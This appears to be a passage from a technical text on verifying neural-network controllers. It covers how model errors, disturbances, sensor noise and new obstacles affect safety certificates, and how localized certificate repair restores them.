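Reach-avoid certificates also cover the system only until it reaches the goal. In the docking test by Kresse and colleagues, the goal is a square with sides of 0.7 metres. If the spacecraft enters this square but the docking mechanism fails and the spacecraft drifts away, the certificate no longer applies. Covering this case would require a proof that the controller can hold the spacecraft in place or retreat safely.

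### Model errors and disturbances

Small errors in the plant model can invalidate a certificate. The car that starts 45 metres from a wall can normally stop in 40 metres. If a wet road reduces its deceleration from 5 to 4.4 m/s², it needs about 45.5 metres to stop and hits the wall, even though the controller brakes exactly as planned.

The usual remedy is to verify the controller for a range of plant parameters. If the deceleration may be anywhere from 4.5 to 5 m/s², the car needs up to 44.4 metres to stop, so full braking from the start is still safe. Allowing for the whole range makes the losing set larger, which leaves less room for other behaviour. If the range comes from data, the guarantee may be only probabilistic, as with the conformal margins that Ma, Kantaros and colleagues use.

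Disturbances such as wind can push the system away from its predicted path at every step. Consider the earlier plant with an added disturbance $w$ of at most 0.1 in either direction:

$$x'=x+u+w,\qquad u=-0.5x .$$

The controller halves the state at each step, so the accumulated effect of the disturbance never exceeds 0.2. Without this correction, the error could reach 5 after 50 steps. A controller that corrects errors quickly therefore needs a much smaller margin for disturbances.

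Kresse and colleagues' models contain no disturbances. Their soundness proof would still hold if disturbances were added, as long as the computed sets covered every possible disturbance. This would make the sets larger, which would probably cause more false alarms and require more repairs. Julian and Kochenderfer found with VerticalCAS that even a slightly larger disturbance can make verification fail.

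Engineers may not know how large a disturbance to expect. In *Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems*, Grover, Zubia and colleagues (2026) instead ask how much disturbance would make an otherwise successful strategy fail. They study systems in which each action can lead to different outcomes with known probabilities, and measure the disturbance in the worst case, on average or by how often it occurs.

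### Sensor noise and rounding

Kresse and colleagues assume that the controller measures the state exactly. With a cell-based controller, a small measurement error near a cell border can make the controller use the wrong cell's action. In the cruise-control test, each cell covers 2.5 metres of distance, so an error of up to 0.25 metres could lead to the wrong cell at about a fifth of all distances. The controller might then take the original, unsafe action in a state where ReachECO had corrected it.

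To account for measurement error, a verifier can enlarge each box by the largest possible error and consider the action of every cell that the enlarged box touches. ReachECO's constraints would also have to change to require that each of these actions be safe. The extra actions would produce more boxes and leave fewer possible repairs. Verification may also fail, as it did for HorizontalCAS with inaccurate position measurements.

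Rounding is easier to handle. A weightless controller runs as an exact digital circuit, so the verifier can check the same function that the system will use. Kresse and colleagues' verifier either bounds the rounding errors in its own calculations or checks that the results are exact. An ordinary neural network's output can vary slightly with the hardware and the order of calculations, but a safety margin can absorb these differences. In a test on linear models, Boetius and colleagues required a margin of 0.01 to avoid rounding problems. A margin may make the repair slightly larger, or impossible if the requirement leaves no room for it.

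### When a new obstacle appears

A certificate also stops being valid when something new blocks the way. Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, update the controller and its proof after deployment. The proof is a neural barrier function $B$ like the one Yu and colleagues train, but with the signs reversed: it is at most zero in the initial states and positive in the unsafe ones. At every control step it must satisfy

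$$B(x')\le\lambda B(x),\qquad 0\le\lambda\le1,$$

where $x'$ is the next state. A value of zero or less can therefore never become positive.

When an obstacle appears, the method draws a box around it and keeps the old controller and barrier function outside this box. Inside, it tries up to three kinds of repair:

1. It keeps the controller and changes only the last layer of the barrier network. This is a linear programme.
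2. If no solution exists, it adjusts the controller as well, using the remaining violations as a training loss.
3. If that fails too, it retrains both networks inside the box.

The linear programme imposes the conditions at grid points, with margins large enough to cover the states in between. It therefore needs no counterexample loop, but the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Reachability analysis then finds where the system can enter and leave the box. The old and new barrier functions must be compatible at these crossings so that a trajectory keeps its guarantee when it moves from one region to the other.

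Lv and colleagues added five obstacles to each of four control problems, and the method restored a certificate every time.

| Control problem | Full retraining, first obstacle | Local repair, first obstacle | Local repair, third obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 1,516 s | 68 s | 14 s |
| B2 | 1,310 s | 50 s | 11 s |
| Mountain car | 1,114 s | 322 s | 29 s |
| Pendulum | failed within 7,200 s | 932 s | 86 s |

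In the reported experiments, local repair was on average 17.3 times faster than full retraining, but retraining succeeded in only three cases, with speed-ups ranging from 3.5 to 26 times. Repairs for later obstacles usually took less time because the method could reuse the barrier function from the previous repair. After all five obstacles, the average reward was 16.2 per cent lower than that of the original controller, although some loss may be unavoidable if the system has to go around the obstacles.

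The system has no certificate for the new obstacle until the repair is finished, which took over 15 minutes in the slowest case. A vehicle would have to stop or keep away from the obstacle in the meantime. A shield can respond sooner, but it adds computation to every run. After about 50 runs on B1 and 100 on B2, this added computation would take as much time in total as the first local repair. Lv and colleagues therefore recommend shielding for obstacles that soon disappear and repair for those that stay.

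The new certificate still requires an accurate plant model, and it covers only the control steps, not the time between them. It also relies on the perception system to report the obstacle's position and shape correctly. An engineer could allow for perception errors by enlarging the reported obstacle, but this leaves less room for a safe path. The size of the surrounding box also affects the repair. On the mountain car, the usual margin around the third obstacle allowed a repair in 12 seconds. A margin 1.4 times as wide required local retraining, which took about 400 seconds. With a margin 0.6 times as wide, the first two kinds of repair failed.
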